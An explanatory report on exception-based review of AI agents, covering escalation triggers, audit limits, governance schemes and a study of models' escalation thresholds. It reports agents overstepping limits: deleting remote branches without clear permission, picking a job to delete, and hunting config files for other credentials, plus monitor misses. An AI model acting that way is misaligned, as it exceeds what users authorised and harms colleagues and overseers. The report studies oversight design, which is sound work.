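# Exception-based review of autonomous AI agents: how agents flag unusual cases and what audits can and cannot catch

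## What exception-based review is and why it is used

Exception-based review is a way of overseeing an AI agent that handles many cases of the same kind, such as refund requests, insurance claims or contracts. The agent works with nobody watching and sends unusual cases to a person, and people check a sample of the rest afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system, containing one or more AI models, that operates in some environment and takes actions there. The ability to take actions makes oversight pressing, because an agent that handles refunds pays them out, whereas an older program might only have recommended them.

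### One case from start to finish

In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, gives the example of an agent flagging an unusual return for a person to review. Suppose a customer sends back a coat forty days after buying it, when the shop allows thirty, and explains that the courier lost the first parcel. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the dates against the shop's policy and decides what to do.

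At this point the agent either raises a flag, a signal that sends the case to a person, or does not. It can raise the flag before or after it acts. If the agent holds the refund and leaves the decision to a person, it escalates the case. If it pays the refund and flags the case, the reviewer can still reverse the payment, with some trouble. Flagging after the action may be good enough for a refund on a coat, but it is not good enough when the agent has deleted a database.

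If the agent raises no flag, the refund goes out, a record goes into the log, and most likely no one ever reads it. At the end of the month, auditors check a sample of these unflagged cases, called the audit sample. An auditor who finds a mistake can correct it and have the agent's instructions changed, but by then the refund has already been paid.

Reviewers and auditors look for problem cases, which are cases that a competent reviewer with full information would have wanted to stop or change. A case can be a problem whether or not the agent thought it was unusual. The late coat return may deserve a refund, in which case the flag took a few minutes to review and changed nothing. A return on day twelve that looks routine may come from a thief using somebody else's order number.

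Firms describe similar arrangements. Fast Company's *Understanding when agentic AI may not always be the solution* (2025) reports on a legal-services provider whose agents highlighted edge cases and anomalies in contract review for people to examine, while lawyers made the final critical decisions. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people there must approve transactions that raise legal, regulatory or ethical questions, and that the company is letting agents do more on their own as its trust in them grows. The system then brings in a person when, for example, a transaction falls outside the agent's scope. Often a second agent decides when to do this. Hodjat did not say how many transactions needed human involvement but did not get it.

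### Approval of every action, and live supervision

One alternative is to have a person approve everything. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, reserves the term "human-in-the-loop" for this arrangement, in which the application cannot complete any task until a person operates or confirms it. Everyday usage is much looser, and Leiva calls the phrase essentially meaningless. In the returns department, a clerk would have to confirm every refund. Each case would nominally get human review, but the clerk would have to spread the same attention over all of them. People who face such prompts all day approve almost every one.

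The other alternative is live supervision, in which a person watches the work as it happens and steps in when something looks wrong. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists chemical plants, nuclear power plants, aircraft and ships among the places with such jobs. Bainbridge (1983) examined plants run by automatic control, where a human operator takes over in abnormal conditions, so leaving exceptions to people is at least four decades old. Control room staff, however, also see the plant running normally and can notice a problem before any alarm sounds. Someone who reviews an agent's flagged cases sees no normal work unless they also do the audits.

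One clear advantage of exception-based review over live supervision is that reviewers have more time to respond. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, asks whether an air traffic controller who gets an automatic alert about a possible collision will have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft. If an agent holds a refund for review, the reviewer can decide on it the next morning.

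Feng and colleagues classify agents into five levels by the role they leave to the user, and exception-based review combines two of these roles. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it meets an obstacle it cannot overcome alone or needs approval for a consequential action. An "observer" can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene. In exception-based review, people are approvers for the cases the agent escalates and little more than observers for the rest. Feng and colleagues think the approver's role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they list as an open question how the agent can reliably know when to seek approval. Telling it to ask before doing anything consequential does not solve the problem, because the agent must still work out which actions are consequential. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses the ability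 to decide when to transfer control back to a human to define one level of autonomy, which it calls "limited autonomy".

### Taylor's exception principle and the levels of automation

The idea of exception-based review comes from factory management. In *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911; first presented in 1903), the American engineer Frederick Taylor described a manager of a large firm who is overwhelmed by "an ocean of letters and reports" and believes he must initial every one. Taylor's remedy was the "exception principle", under which the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or set standards. An assistant goes through these first and points out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then get a full view of progress in a few minutes, which leaves him time to think about policy and study the "character and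 fitness" of his important men.

Parts of Taylor's method carry over badly to AI agents. Taylor's exceptions are picked out by an assistant who did not do the work, whereas an agent ordinarily picks out the exceptions in its own work. Taylor's summaries also cover every element of the business, so a bad week in the foundry appears as a below-average figure even if no one there thought it worth mentioning. The summaries rely on what Taylor calls "prompt and reliable written returns" from the shop floor. An operator who relies only on the agent's flags still has less to read, but loses the independent assistant and the comparison with averages.

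Computers enter this history with Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It proposed ten levels of automation, from a human who gets no help to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for designers.

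Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces the scale in simplified wording. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto. At level 7, the computer acts and then always informs the human, and at level 8 it informs the human only on request. At level 9, it informs the human "if it, the computer, decides to".

Level 9 is a fair description of flags that an agent raises after it has acted. The audit sample adds a little of level 8, since auditors ask about cases on which the agent kept quiet. An escalated case belongs at level 5 or below, because nothing happens until a person agrees. Exception-based review therefore has no single place on the scale. The level changes from one case to the next, and the agent's own judgement changes it. Inagaki's chapter deals with systems that shift control between human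 and machine as conditions vary, and he counts the question of who decides on the shift among the most crucial in the field. (When Sheridan printed the scale again in 2014 it had nine levels, and the missing one was the level at which the computer decides whether to tell. He gave no reason.)

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He would rather treat the two as separate dimensions and aim for high levels of both. His argument is reasonable for flagged cases, since a person who examines a few hundred cases carefully may well have more control than one who initials tens of thousands. But people do lose control over unflagged cases, because nobody reviews them when they happen and most are never audited.

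### The cost of human review

Operators accept that loss because human review is expensive and does not get faster when agents do. McKinsey's guide *Where AI agents pay off*, which quotes model prices as of early July 2026, breaks down the variable running costs of an agent on a customer-service task in banking. Human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of these costs, while tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for model use, frequently account for just 20 to 25 per cent.

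These percentages leave out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, and McKinsey does not say how many banks they are based on. They also come from a business with heavy compliance duties. McKinsey notes that code generation uses far more tokens and that highly predictable workflows may need less oversight.

Even so, this spending appears to cover only partial review. For the onboarding of new bank customers, McKinsey would expect risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agent's runs. It does not say that oversight's 70 to 75 per cent share of variable costs assumes a similar review rate. If it does, and if oversight costs rise in proportion to the number of reviews, checking every run would multiply variable costs by roughly four to eight.

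Suppose each review takes ten minutes and a reviewer has 150 hours a month for the work. That reviewer can check 900 cases a month. If an agent handles 100,000 cases a month, checking all of them would take about 111 reviewers, while checking 2,000 would take two or three. When people check every case, the number of reviewers limits how much work the agent can complete, and a faster agent only lengthens the queue.

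Advice to businesses follows from this. McKinsey tells them to redesign workflows to reduce exception rates and simplify review. In *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work*, BCG advises banks to shift onboarding tasks to supervised, auditable agents and move staff to exception handling and judgement. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that approval should depend on risk. He says a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need a person's approval, while assembling documents may not. Consultancies and software vendors have an interest in banks buying agents, so their enthusiasm warrants some scepticism. Pan does concede that the industry still needs evidence on where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay.

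The advice to reduce exception rates also has a flaw. The number of exceptions falls when fewer cases go wrong, but it also falls when the agent flags fewer of the cases that do go wrong, and the saving on reviewers is the same either way.

### What the operator can count and what it cannot

A numerical example helps to keep the two apart. An agent handles 100,000 cases a month, of which 500 are problem cases. It flags 2,000 cases, and 400 of these are problem cases. The numbers are invented, but they fix all the others:

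| | Problem cases | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 97,900 | 98,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Four measures summarise the table:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are problem cases: 500 out of 100,000, or 0.5 per cent.
- *Flag sensitivity* is the share of problem cases that get flagged: 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent.
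- *Flag precision* is the share of flagged cases that are problem cases: 400 out of 2,000, or 20 per cent.
- The *residual rate* is the share of unflagged cases that are problem cases: 100 out of 98,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

A precision of 20 per cent is forty times better than chance, because problem cases are rare. If the agent had picked its 2,000 cases at random, about ten of them would have been problem cases, instead of 400. The precision will still feel poor to a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in four flagged cases out of five.

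The residual rate misleads in the opposite direction, because most cases are sound to begin with. An operator could truthfully report that 99.9 per cent of unflagged cases are sound, but the figure would be 99.5 per cent even if the agent never flagged anything. The rate also counts all missed cases equally, so it would be the same whether the 100 missed cases were all small overpayments or one of them had emptied a customer's account.

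The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, knows about the 2,000 flags from the log. It knows about the 400 because people reviewed every flagged case, assuming they judged correctly. It does not know about the 500 or the 100, so precision is the only one of the four measures it can calculate.

A little algebra shows what is missing. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for flag sensitivity and $f$ for the share of all cases that the agent flags. Then

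$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{f}, \qquad \text{residual rate} = \frac{(1-s)\,b}{1-f}.$$

The operator knows that the flag rate $f$ is 2 per cent and that precision is 20 per cent. Multiplying them gives the share of all cases that were problems the agent caught, $s\,b$ = 0.4 per cent. The residual rate depends on the sensitivity $s$ and the base rate $b$ separately, but the operator can learn only their product from the review queue. If the month had contained 420 problem cases, the agent would have missed 20, a sensitivity of 95 per cent. If it had contained 4,000, the agent would have missed 3,600, a sensitivity of 10 per cent. In either case, reviewers would have seen 2,000 flags, of which 400 were warranted.

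Reviewers cannot learn much about how many problem cases the agent misses from trends in how many they find. Suppose they find 300 next month, down from 400. There may have been only 375 problem cases, of which the agent flagged 80 per cent, as before, and missed 75. Or there may have been 500, as before, of which it flagged 60 per cent and missed 200. However carefully reviewers work through the queue, they cannot tell which happened, because the missed cases are not in it. To find out, the operator has to check cases the agent did not flag, insert test cases with known answers, or use something other than the agent to look for missed cases.

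## What counts as an exception

In the example, the agent flags 2,000 cases a month because something about them is unusual. "Unusual" can mean at least four things, and an agent told to flag anything unusual has to guess which of them the shop had in mind. A case may be:

- *unlike past cases*: it differs from those the agent or the shop has handled before;
- *uncertain to the agent*: the agent puts its chance of being right below some level;
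- *costly if wrong*: a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo;
- *outside the agent's authority*: nobody entitled to permit the action has permitted it.

### One example of each

Suppose the shop starts selling umbrellas and a customer returns one in the first week. No earlier case involved an umbrella, but this one is otherwise ordinary. The thirty-day rule plainly covers it, and the agent is allowed to pay the £12 refund.

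Another customer returns a scarf, and the agent cannot tell whether a mark in the photograph is a stain or a shadow. The agent sees such photographs every day and is allowed to decide either way, and a wrong decision would cost the shop £15.

A case can stand out solely because of the size of a possible mistake. For example, a hotel chain returns its surplus uniforms to a shop every spring and expects a refund of about £20,000. The shop's AI agent has handled this return before, the paperwork is clear, and the shop has set no limit on refunds.

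Finally, a customer asks for the £5 voucher that the shop's staff routinely give when a parcel arrives late. The log contains thousands of these vouchers, and the customer clearly qualifies. But the shop authorised the agent to pay refunds and never mentioned vouchers.

None of these cases is necessarily a problem. A competent reviewer would readily approve the umbrella refund, and probably the uniforms too. The four meanings are only rough guides to which cases may be problems, and each requires different information. To find cases unlike past ones, the operator needs records of past cases. To find high-stakes cases, it needs to know what each action can do, and to find unauthorised ones, it needs the terms of the agent's permission. Software other than the agent can store all of this information, and only the fourth meaning, uncertainty, depends on the agent's own estimate.

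### Hard cases

Based on what the agent can see, the thief who returns goods on day twelve with somebody else's order number fits none of the four definitions. The return looks familiar, the agent is confident, the sum is small, and refunds are its job. On the full facts, the case is an exception because the shop never allowed refunds to anyone but the buyer. But an operator can only write rules about information that some system holds at the time. In practice, a case counts as unusual only if it looks unusual on the available record, which excludes confident mistakes on familiar-looking cases. All 100 missed cases in the example could be of this kind.

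The umbrella return causes the opposite problem, which is too many flags. No two customers write the same message, so every case is new in some respect, and the operator has to choose which differences matter. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. That test works because distance is a number that can be compared with past routes. A crude comparison of product codes would flag every umbrella return, each taking ten minutes of a reviewer's time, until somebody switched it off.

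IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, and its examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Many of these actions are routine. Every refund is a payment, and nearly every case ends with an email to the customer, so a shop that took the examples literally would be back to approving nearly everything, including emails confirming £12 refunds that nobody would want to unsend. Whether an action can be reversed also depends on time, since a bank may be able to recall a payment the next morning but not a month later. A usable trigger therefore has to depend on how bad a mistake would be and how long it could still be corrected.

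The hardest cases are those where the agent must infer what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's internal log of incidents with its coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, where colleagues may also be using them, worked out a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Programmers delete branches routinely, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agent was unsure. The case was exceptional because the deletion was irreversible and the user had not made clear which branches the agent could delete.

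In another incident, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent had chosen the target, and the job could have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic now handles such cases with a monitor, a separate system that examines the agent's actions and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applied to every action, this rule would halt the agent at every step, so Anthropic lets some actions through unchecked, such as reading files and editing those inside the project folder. The rule is still hard to apply. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as consent to the action.

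Anthropic also separates overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, and a question that gets an agent to flag one may miss the other. In an overeager case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Asking how confident it was would not have caught this, because it may have been right that the credentials would work, even though nobody had said it could use them. In an honest mistake, an agent deletes a branch that it wrongly believes is its own. Asking whether it has permission would not catch this, because it would answer that it may delete its own branches.

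Some exceptions need only a quick question to a person. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, describes a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The support agent asks a person a short question with fixed options, and a default applies if nobody answers in time. The choice of default matters because an agent that goes ahead by default treats silence as consent.

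Under the same protocol, agents that decline to act give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit of authority. With these labels, a reviewer at the shop could see that the voucher case is about authority, skip the customer's evidence and check whether the agent may issue vouchers.

### Written triggers and the agent's own judgement

An operator can write down in advance which cases go to a person, or let the agent decide. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives typical written triggers: payments above a threshold, and searches containing words related to credentials or finance. It calls such controls "hard" because they force the system to block or escalate the action.

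Written triggers are predictable. Before the shop introduces a £200 limit on refunds, it can count how many of last month's cases the limit would have caught. It can then test the limit with a refund of £201 and expect the same result every time. IMDA recommends fixed safeguards like this over written instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. If an agent must not use a tool, removing its access is safer than telling it not to use the tool.

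The weakness of these rules is that somebody has to think of them first. No one at the shop wrote a rule about strangers quoting other people's order numbers, and a limit on each refund doesn't prevent harm spread over many ordinary cases. Anthropic had a similar problem when it listed user-granted permissions that were too broad to keep, such as unrestricted access to the command line. It admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

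A partial remedy is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. IMDA suggests denying by default any new action that no approval policy covers. In the shop, this would catch the voucher, even if nobody had foreseen that the agent might issue one. It would miss the thief's refund, because refunds are permitted and the list doesn't account for unforeseen circumstances in which the agent might give one.

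Applying named categories also takes more judgement than it appears to. Software can compare a sum of money with a limit, but a rule to escalate legal threats requires someone to decide whether "you will be hearing from me" is one. If the agent decides, the trigger is only as reliable as the agent's reading of the message. A list of keywords removes that judgement but is cruder, and would flag a satisfied customer who mentions being a lawyer.

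Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, prefer to put the checks inside the agent's own reasoning. Before each consequential action, the agent consults four layers of rules, from global to situation-specific, then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates. Drawing on organisational psychology, they argue that people who have internalised rules follow them more reliably than people who obey only when watched, and they report that their case studies support this for agents. But they concede that a language model does not internalise rules as a person does. It reads them afresh each time and can reach different verdicts on the same question in different runs. The comparison with employees therefore gives their argument much less support.

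The great advantage of judgement is that it lets an agent respond to something nobody foresaw. An agent might notice that a customer's message describes a different coat from the one in the order, although no rule mentions this. But judgement is hard to check, because the shop learns little from one correctly flagged return about what the agent will do with the next.

Many systems use both. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework* combines hard controls with "soft" ones, which produce warnings that the system may weigh against the context before it allows or escalates an action. IMDA prefers fixed rules but accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where the risk is hard to define, as with harmful content.

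### The combined rule

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook on building agents, puts the two approaches into one formula:

$$\text{Escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \ \lor\ \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \ \lor\ \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

$p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action succeeds. If it falls below the escalation threshold, $\tau_{\text{conf}}$, the agent hands the case to a person. $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ is a list of irreversible actions, and $B_{\text{auto}}$ is the most the agent may spend on its own. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so any one condition is enough.

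The confidence condition covers cases where the agent is uncertain. The other two cover many, but not all, of the cases where a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose the agent blocks a customer's account on suspicion of fraud. The shop can undo the block and spends no money on it, but an innocent customer may be unable to buy anything in the week before Christmas.

The formula only partly covers authority, because a spending limit is just one limit on what an agent may do. The £5 voucher passes all three tests if the shop can cancel it. Above the formula, Roitman lists a task "outside defined scope" as a reason to escalate, but the formula omits it.

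The formula has no separate condition for cases unlike past ones, so it catches the umbrella only if its novelty lowers the agent's confidence. Missing the umbrella does no harm, but the gap matters more when the agent mistakes a new kind of fraud for an easy case.

The formula also tests confidence and cost separately, although the right threshold for one depends on the other. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the confidence threshold for a perfectly calibrated agent, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Acting with confidence $p$ costs, on average, $(1-p)$ times the cost of an error, while escalating costs one review. The two are equal when $p = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$. If a review costs £5, the agent should escalate below 90 per cent confidence when an error costs £50, and below 99.9 per cent when an error costs £5,000.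 Using a single threshold for both cases would waste reviews on the smaller one or take too much risk with the larger one.

A case is flagged if it meets any of the conditions, so a new condition can only add flags. Suppose the shop adds a spending limit that flags 1,000 cases the agent would have missed, ten of them problem cases. Reviewers now see 3,000 flagged cases, of which 410 are problems. Flag sensitivity rises from 80 to 82 per cent, and flag precision falls from 20 to just under 14 per cent. If the ten include a £20,000 mistake, the extra 1,000 reviews may be well worth their cost.

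### How current guidance draws the line

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services' advice to its cloud customers, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions are labeled "autonomous", and the agent takes them on its own. Medium-risk actions are labeled "notify", and they go ahead but the operator is told. High-risk or irreversible actions are labeled "approve" and need a person's explicit consent. On the ten-level scale of automation, "notify" matches level 7 and "approve" matches level 5.

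The customer writes these tiers as policies, and a gateway enforces them before the agent can act. The agent's confidence doesn't affect the tier, so overconfidence cannot move an action into a lower one. But the tiers classify kinds of action rather than individual cases. If the agent can issue refunds under £200 autonomously, it can also issue one to a thief. AWS adds an automated filter for policy violations, which is meant to leave people only "the genuinely ambiguous cases", but the tiers send every high-risk action to a person, however clear the case.

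IMDA names four kinds of checkpoint for human approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, outlier or atypical behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. The third kind includes both cases unlike past ones, such as an unusually long delivery route, and actions outside the agent's authority, such as opening a database unrelated to its work. Uncertainty is not among the four, although IMDA recommends showing reviewers a confidence score.

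The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, largely lets each institution decide what counts as an exception. In July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial and technology firms. SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains how it works. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The system confirms that the agent is registered, then looks up the relevant controls in the institution's rulebook, which draws on company policy, regulation, product rules and the user's own instructions. A "disposition engine" compares the action with these controls and selects one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute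 or observe. A tamper-evident log records each decision.

Under SAFR, an exception is whatever the rulebook defines as one. This works well for questions about what an agent is authorised to do. Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, has since said that instructions to agents should specify what they may do, with any limits and conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. He also wants stronger controls for agents with more discretion and impact. The record is the weak point because the agent supplies it. If the agent has misread a case, its stated reasons will contain the same misreading, and Rajah & Tann Asia mentions no independent check on whether the evidence is true.

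Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate any. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it in future, because they came to ask about earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) reports that MAS has also released an open-source implementation for firms to experiment with.

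Set against the four meanings, the schemes leave different gaps:

| | Unlike past cases | Uncertain to the agent | Costly if wrong | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roitman's formula | No | Yes | Irreversible or expensive actions | Only the spending limit |
| IMDA | Yes | No | Yes | Systems outside the agent's work, and users' own limits |
| AWS's tiers | No | No | Yes | No, but a separate filter checks for policy violations |
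| SAFR | If the institution writes a rule | If the institution writes a rule | If the institution writes a rule | Yes |

An operator could combine them to get some coverage under every heading, but would also have to keep the result up to date. Wei You Pan writes in The Business Times that agents take on new tasks while the policies that govern them still change "at human speed". He asked an executive at a global bank whether an agent's permissions could be adjusted on the spot when circumstances shifted, and the executive said this was a difficult question.

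### "The agent knows the case best"

Some people will find all this machinery unnecessary. The agent has read the whole case, they may say, so it should decide what is unusual. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The agent has more information about the case than anyone else at the time.
2. Whoever has the most information about a case can best tell whether it is unusual.
3. Whoever can best tell whether a case is unusual should decide whether a person reviews it.
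4. Therefore the agent should decide.

An agent often does have more information than a fixed rule. It has read the messages, the order and the policy, while a spending limit uses only one number. But that information is not enough when the deciding fact is missing from the record. The agent asked to clean up old branches, for example, didn't know which ones the user meant.

The step from having information to recognising an unusual case is weaker, because the gap in understanding that causes an error can also hide it. An agent that deletes a branch because it wrongly believes the branch is its own will see nothing unusual in the deletion. Rereading the case does not help if the agent interprets it the same way. In The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026), the former MAS head offers a similar opinion, that agents "do not always know when an instruction no longer makes sense".

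This objection has limits, because many errors leave traces that an agent can notice, such as conflicting dates or a photograph it cannot make out. People catch some of their own mistakes on a second look, and agents may too. But suppose that in a fifth of problem cases, the misunderstanding that causes the mistake also makes the case look ordinary to the agent. Flag sensitivity then cannot exceed 80 per cent, wherever the shop sets the escalation threshold, unless the agent also flags ordinary-looking cases, which make up nearly all of its work.

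Judging every case better than anyone else would not give an agent the sole right to decide. Menon observes that a family office does not approve every trade its outside portfolio manager makes, but it does set boundaries. These apply even though the manager presumably knows the portfolio better than the family does. They protect the family if he is wrong or has his own reasons for not asking.

The agent's knowledge justifies letting it add flags, since it may notice the wrong coat in a customer's message when no written trigger has flagged the case. It does not justify letting the agent cancel a flag that a written trigger has raised, because the agent may be most confident that a flag is unnecessary when it has misunderstood the case.

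## Whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong

The flags an agent raises on its own judgement are only as reliable as its estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it confidently mistakes a stain for a shadow in the scarf photograph, it raises no flag. A limit on large refunds, by contrast, works however confident the agent is.

### The escalation threshold

Under the formula in *Act or Escalate?*, by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below $1 - c_\ell/c_w$, where $c_\ell$ is the cost of a review and $c_w$ is the cost of an error. If a review costs the shop £5 and an error costs £100, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 95 per cent.

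Now suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases and is right 85 per cent of the time but believes it is right 95 per cent of the time. Its confidence is not below the threshold, so it acts. It expects 50 errors, which would cost £5,000, the same as reviewing everything. It makes 150 errors, which cost £15,000, so its overconfidence has cost the shop £10,000, or £10 a case.

Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time but believes it is right only 90 per cent of the time will escalate, and the shop will pay £5 for a review to avoid an average loss of £1. The shop can never waste more than the £5 review this way, but overconfidence can cost it a net £95 when the agent skips review on a case it is bound to get wrong.

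A constant bias causes losses near the threshold. If the agent overstates every chance by ten points, a threshold of 95 per cent works as one of 85. The agent still escalates a case with a true chance of 60 per cent, because its estimate of 70 is below the threshold. The shop loses money on cases with a true chance between 85 and 95 per cent, which the agent should escalate but doesn't.

The formula assumes the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption. It studies a small model that hands work to a larger one, but the same arithmetic applies to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is right with probability $q$, the threshold falls to $q - c_\ell/c_w$. A reviewer who is right 97 per cent of the time lowers the shop's threshold from 95 to 92 per cent, because escalating now costs £8 on average, made up of £5 for the review and £3 for the reviewer's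 mistakes.

The worked example also assumes that every error costs the same. The £20,000 return of uniforms would need a threshold of 99.975 per cent. The shop could hardly check whether the agent can distinguish that from 99.9 per cent, because it would need thousands of such returns to count the errors. For very costly mistakes, a written limit is a safer trigger for review.

### Calibration and ranking

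A well-calibrated agent may still flag the wrong cases. To flag the right ones, it also needs to give lower confidence to the cases it gets wrong than to the ones it gets right. An agent can rank cases well in this way and still be poorly calibrated.

Of the shop's 100,000 cases, 500 are problem cases, and we can assume that each one missed costs £100. An agent that states 99.5 per cent confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding exceptions. Its confidence never drops below 95 per cent, so it flags nothing, and the shop loses £50,000. The agent in the original example flags 2,000 cases and misses 100 problem cases, which costs £10,000 in reviews and £10,000 in errors. It saves the shop £30,000 a month compared with the first agent, even though it is no better calibrated.

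Suppose an agent states 60 per cent confidence on every sound case and 50 per cent on every problem case. Its calibration is terrible, and with a threshold of 95 per cent it would escalate all 100,000 cases. But it ranks every problem case below every sound one, so if the shop moved the threshold to 55 per cent, the agent would flag exactly the 500 problem cases.

An operator can correct poor calibration without changing the agent, by moving the review threshold or rescaling the confidence scores, if it has enough cases with known outcomes. These must include cases the agent was confident about, which don't reach the review queue. If the agent's confidence isn't generally lower when it is wrong, no threshold will separate its likely errors from the rest.

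Researchers separately measure whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate and whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Expected calibration error measures the first. It groups cases by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate, so zero is best. AUROC measures the second. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

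### Eight models and their hidden thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models had to predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated more highly. The researchers used a fifth dataset, of ethical dilemmas involving self-driving cars, as a secondary check.

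Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about similar cases (for example, that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan), then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers varied the strength of the hints to measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 per cent escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

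These thresholds ranged from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Model size did not predict them. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 per cent. The models had no information about what an error would cost, so most of these defaults are neither right nor wrong. A threshold of 53 per cent suits a task where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91 per cent suits one where it costs about eleven times as much. A threshold above 100 per cent is wrong whatever the costs, because the model would escalate most predictions that are certain to be right. For the shop, where an error costs as much as twenty reviews, GPT-5-mini would act far too readily.

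To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint. If a model then escalated as often as it had when the hint implied 90 per cent accuracy, they put its self-estimate at 90 per cent. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66 per cent. This figure is rough because no model gave a number for its own accuracy, and because several of the escalation curves both rose and fell, so one escalation rate could match more than one accuracy.

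An agent's average estimate of its own accuracy can be close to correct even when its estimates for particular groups of cases are far off. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80 per cent, and its actual accuracy was 78 per cent. However, it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. An operator who checked only the average would have approved a model that sent loan applications for review unnecessarily and let through errors on the comments.

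The researchers then tried to move the thresholds by prompting. They told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75 per cent the right threshold, and also let them reason for longer. The table shows the share of decisions to act or escalate that matched that threshold.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
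| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The baseline models were not given the rule that would apply to them, so their low scores are unsurprising. Qwen3.5-9B's behavior barely changed when it was given the costs, which is more worrying. An operator who writes "mistakes are expensive" into an agent's instructions should check that this makes the agent escalate more.

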